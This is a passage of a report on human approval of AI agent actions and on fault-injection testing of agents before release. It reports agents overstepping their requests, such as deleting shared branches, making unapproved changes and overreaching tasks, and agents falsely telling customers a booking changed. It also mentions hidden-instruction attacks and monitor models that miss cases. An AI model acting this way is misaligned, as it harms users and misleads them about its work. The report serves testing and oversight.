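Approval makes most sense when an action is hard to reverse, affects other people, or has a target the agent guessed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples based on incidents at the company. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of the code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In the refund task, the order lookup needs no approval, but a refund that conflicts with the payment record does.

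*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely mainly on frequent permission prompts or on a model that approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

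These testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify its decision to have a model review commands by default. That model blocked 89% of the same commands, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour in an earlier test. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The model also doesn't read tool results, so it couldn't detect that an $18.00 refund came from an outdated total.

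Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found similar lapses among people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the actions that overreached. Excluding one of these, a call to the airport that most people probably saw as helpful, lowers the figure to 32%.

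*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval too often can be less safe than asking rarely, because tired reviewers stop reading. The decline in Anthropic's study fits this, but even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Yan's results also show that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. One group set its own rules in advance and saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but still approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the request. Yan added some participants to that group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

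The information shown to a reviewer may matter more than the number of approval prompts. A request to "refund $18.00 on order A-1047" looks fine unless it also shows that the customer paid $48.60 for three mugs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, based on software practitioners' experiences, that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

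However, better displays don't always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident while missing defects in an agent's code that weren't obvious, partly because they ran only generic checks. An operator can measure how well reviewers detect errors by occasionally planting a known error and counting how many reviewers catch it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes.

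### An agent that mostly reads

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, gives its incident-triage agent narrow access and leaves the choice of response to an engineer. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent investigates each alarm through read-only accounts and posts its findings on a ticket, with links to the queries behind them. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put the rest behind a control. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on duty read it and chose what to do.

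The engineer judges one finished report instead of hundreds of commands. This is similar to reviewing a plan, and Claude Code users rejected plans much more often than single requests. The team also guards against duplicates among the few calls that write. When ten agents investigate the same fault, a shared record with a conditional write lets only one of them open a ticket with the team responsible.

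This is a company's description of its own practice, and Somarouthu doesn't report how often the diagnoses were wrong. Read-only access keeps the agent from breaking anything directly, but an engineer can still act on a bad diagnosis, much as an Amazon engineer acted on advice from an outdated wiki.

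## How can an agent be tested for tool faults before it is released?

Before release, a shop can test whether its agent would pay the $18.00 refund by deliberately giving it the stale order total in a test copy of the shop's systems. One such test is easy to set up, but it is harder to choose faults that matter and to repeat the test often enough to trust the result.

### A replay test, step by step

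The test compares a normal run with one in which a single tool result has changed. For the refund on order A-1047, it goes like this:

1. The developer loads a test copy of the shop's records, runs the task and saves every tool call and result. This run ends with a refund of $16.20.
2. The developer picks a call to disturb, `get_order`, and changes the total in its saved result from 48.60 to 54.00.
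3. The developer resets the records and starts the task again. In a longer task, the harness would answer all calls before the chosen one from the saved results.
4. The agent receives the altered total and continues. Its later calls run live against the test copy, because no saved result exists for a refund it didn't request the first time.
5. A program compares the final records and the agent's closing message with the correct outcome.

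Replay matters because restarting a task often produces a different run. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 failed runs of three multi-agent frameworks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they restarted the task, the same failure came back 68% of the time. When they replayed the saved model replies and tool results up to a chosen point and ran only the rest live, it came back 81% of the time. So a developer who changes a prompt and reruns the task once has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the old failure disappear even if the change did nothing. Replay also requires the developer to reset or isolate everything outside the agent. Otherwise, a refund issued in the first run may still be on record during the second.

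Replaying too much makes the test useless, because the new code never runs if the harness also answers the later calls from the record. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, showed this with six small incidents and simulated models. In one incident, the agent used an order number as the refund amount. They added a safeguard to each faulty tool, then made 192 small changes to the safeguards' code to see which a test would detect. A test that ran the tool live detected 51, and a test that replayed every call detected none. Most of the changes the live test missed affected code that the recorded input never reached, since each recording covers only one case.

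The final comparison should cover all the records, including those the agent had no reason to change. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran agents on simulated office tasks, including one where a board had to approve a change before the agent made it. Agents did damage in 58 runs of that task. The benchmark's own check scored 21 of these runs as successes because it covered only the columns named in the goal, and the agents had altered others.

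### AgentCheck: 120 scenarios and five agents

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes an open-source tool, released in July 2026, that runs this kind of test on any agent that uses MCP. The tool saves the tool results from a clean run, then runs the agent again and alters one of them. If a later call matches a saved one, the agent gets the saved result. Otherwise, the call goes to the real tool. The developer can then add a safeguard and repeat the same fault.

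AgentCheck comes with 12 types of fault and ten scenarios for each. Four types are tool errors (timeouts, server errors, refused permission and renamed fields), and four are bad data (outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results). The other four are deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool result.

| Model | Tool errors passed (of 40) | Bad data passed (of 40) | Attacks passed (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
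|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in each of two harnesses | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on the bad data faults. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and AgentCheck replaced the 2024 figure of 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The altered result still included the year 2011. Llama and both Gemini agents presented the old figure as current, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave the newer one.

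Mazumder and Lia also tested safeguards on the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its score on outdated data stayed about the same (4 before, 3 after). Safeguards can also interfere with each other. With retries and two other safeguards switched on, the agent passed only 6 of the 10 timeout scenarios.

Retries also raised the score on refused permission from 3 to 10, but this gain seems inflated. AgentCheck disturbs only one call, so the repeated call presumably reached a working tool, whereas a real service that refuses access will usually refuse again. A confirmed fix in AgentCheck therefore shows only that the agent handles the fault when it lasts for one call. A pass also depends on what the agent said and did after the fault, not on the final state of the records.

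### How many runs are enough?

The same agent can pass a scenario in one run and fail it in another. In AgentCheck's main comparison, the Llama agent passed 5 of 10 refused-permission scenarios, but it passed 3 of the same 10 when Mazumder and Lia reran them as a baseline for the safeguards. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task left matching records only 63.3% of the time, even without a fault.

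If an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| The agent fails once in | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5 runs | 14 |
| 10 runs | 29 |
| 20 runs | 59 |
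| 50 runs | 149 |
| 100 runs | 299 |
| 1,000 runs | 2,995 |

A short test without failures proves little. By the same formula, after 20 clean runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the same level of confidence. At that rate, a shop that handles 1,000 such refunds a month would make about 140 wrong ones. The runs also have to repeat the same scenario, because running 149 different scenarios once each gives an idea of the average failure rate but could easily miss a failure that occurs a fifth of the time in one of them.

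Khurdi measured how often a single run misses real damage. The study covered nine models, 20 tasks and 2,128 runs without injected faults. Software reset the database before each run and compared it with the original afterwards. No combination of model and task did damage every time; the highest rate was 12 runs in 16. Among the 13 combinations that did damage in the development phase, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. For the models held back for a later check, the figure was 57.5%, but only five combinations did damage, fewer than the preset minimum of eight.

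More capable models did damage on fewer tasks, but the damage was no easier to catch. Llama-3.1-8B did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one, where it made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss it 84% of the time, and a developer would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Because the estimate is based on only five damaging runs, the number needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 55. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

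### How the mix of faults shapes the score

A single reliability score averages over the faults the tester chose, which are often the ones agents handle best. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research questions and 26 airline customer service tasks. Their 12 measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well a model predicts its own failures, and how serious its violations are. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly.

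Most models did very well on one of those measures, robustness to faults, which is the success rate with faults divided by the rate without them. The mix of faults explains much of this. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%, so 90% were obvious failures. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty results, and none of the faults was a plausible but wrong value.

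Few of these faults may have reached the agent. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode, the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments followed this code, the agent encountered a fault in about 21 of every 1,000 calls, and about 19 of those were loud. A score near the maximum is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a stale total.

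Gupta's ReliabilityBench, from January 2026, uses a more varied mix of faults. It measures success over repeated runs, with reworded requests and with faults, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. Rewording lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. At the fault level Gupta tested, 17.5% of calls had faults. Half of these faults were timeouts and rate limits and 15% were stale data, so only about 1 call in 40 returned stale data.

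Gupta also tested some faults separately. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts only, 97.5% with incomplete results only and 93.75% with rate limits only. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by only four runs, which could easily be chance. Gupta did not test stale data separately.

The AgentCheck results let us estimate the effect of the mix of faults. The table leaves out the attacks and compares an equal mix of tool errors and bad data with one with 90% tool errors.

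| Model | Pass rate, equal mix | Pass rate, 90% tool errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.8% | 61.8% |

DeepSeek's 11-point lead over Gemini almost disappears, although neither agent has changed. Developers should therefore report a separate result for each type of fault.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

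The emphasis on crashes and timeouts probably comes partly from the history of the method. *Chaos engineering* grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that deliberately caused failures in live systems to check that the service kept running. The best known is Chaos Monkey. Engineers at Netflix described the approach in a 2016 article, and Gupta adapted it to agents. Tests of this kind traditionally disrupt machines and network links, but an agent can also fail when every machine is working, because it relies on a wrong number.

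In *ChaosLLM*, an early attempt at such testing from 2025, Iannillo had GPT-4, a smaller version of it and o3 answer five simple questions with the help of tools such as a calculator. All 45 runs with slow tools ended correctly. But when a tool's answer was slightly off, 24 of 45 runs gave a wrong answer without any warning, according to the table of results (26 according to the text).

Those faults lasted for the whole run, though Iannillo notes that most production incidents are brief. AgentCheck has the opposite limitation, because each of its faults affects only one call. A good set of tests includes both transient and permanent faults. Testers can base the mix on bug reports, as Iannillo and colleagues later did. But people report only the problems they notice, so faults that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented there too.

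Even a test that uses a realistic fault can lead to the wrong conclusion. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a test proves when an agent accepts a false result. In one test, the agent asks an airline's system to change a booking, and the system reports success but changes nothing. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have looked up the unchanged booking and ignored it, or it may never have looked.

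The researchers ran 1,191 tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main comparison, agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. They had seen the unchanged booking before relying on the message in only 17 of those 101 runs. They saw it afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. The customer gets the same wrong answer in every case, but the cases need different fixes. The harness can read the booking back automatically if the agent never looked at it, but may have to block the claim if the agent looked and ignored what it found.

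Small details of the set-up also changed the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, the number of runs that relied on the false message rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. They also tested a fault that moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs, even though the same tool result showed both dates.

### What a release test should record

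Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends making fault tests a condition of release. Its *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* divides the failures to test into three groups: broken tools and services, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and disruptions to a business process, such as a late approval or a new data format. According to AWS, teams most often miss the last group, because every component still responds normally. AWS also recommends turning each production incident into a new test that runs whenever the agent's behaviour changes, and tracking pass rates over time. The guidance does not say how many runs a test needs. AWS sells the testing services it recommends.

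The table shows what the shop could record for the stale total. The results in it are invented.

| What to record | Entry for the refund test |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, harness and tool descriptions | The exact versions intended for release |
| The fault and how long it lasts | `get_order` returns 54.00 instead of 48.60, on every call |
| Result without the fault | Correct refund in 148 of 149 runs |
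| Runs in which the agent met the fault | 149 of 149 |
| Runs in which it saw the payment record before paying | 131 |
| Changes to the records | $16.20 refunded in 128 runs, $18.00 in 12, nothing in 9 |
| What the agent told the customer | No mention of a conflict in any of the 12 wrong refunds |

The fault-free result shows whether the agent can do the task. The number of runs in which the agent encountered the fault also matters, because an agent can pass by never calling the faulty tool. In Iannillo's experiment, when the tool never responded, every correct answer came from an agent that had solved the problem without it.

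The shop also has to decide in advance which results will block a release. AWS recommends blocking any version that handles failures worse than the last one, but chance alone can make a version look worse. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and the shop runs 50 tests before each release. Even if the agent doesn't change, the new test will show more failures than the old one over 40% of the time. The shop needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.
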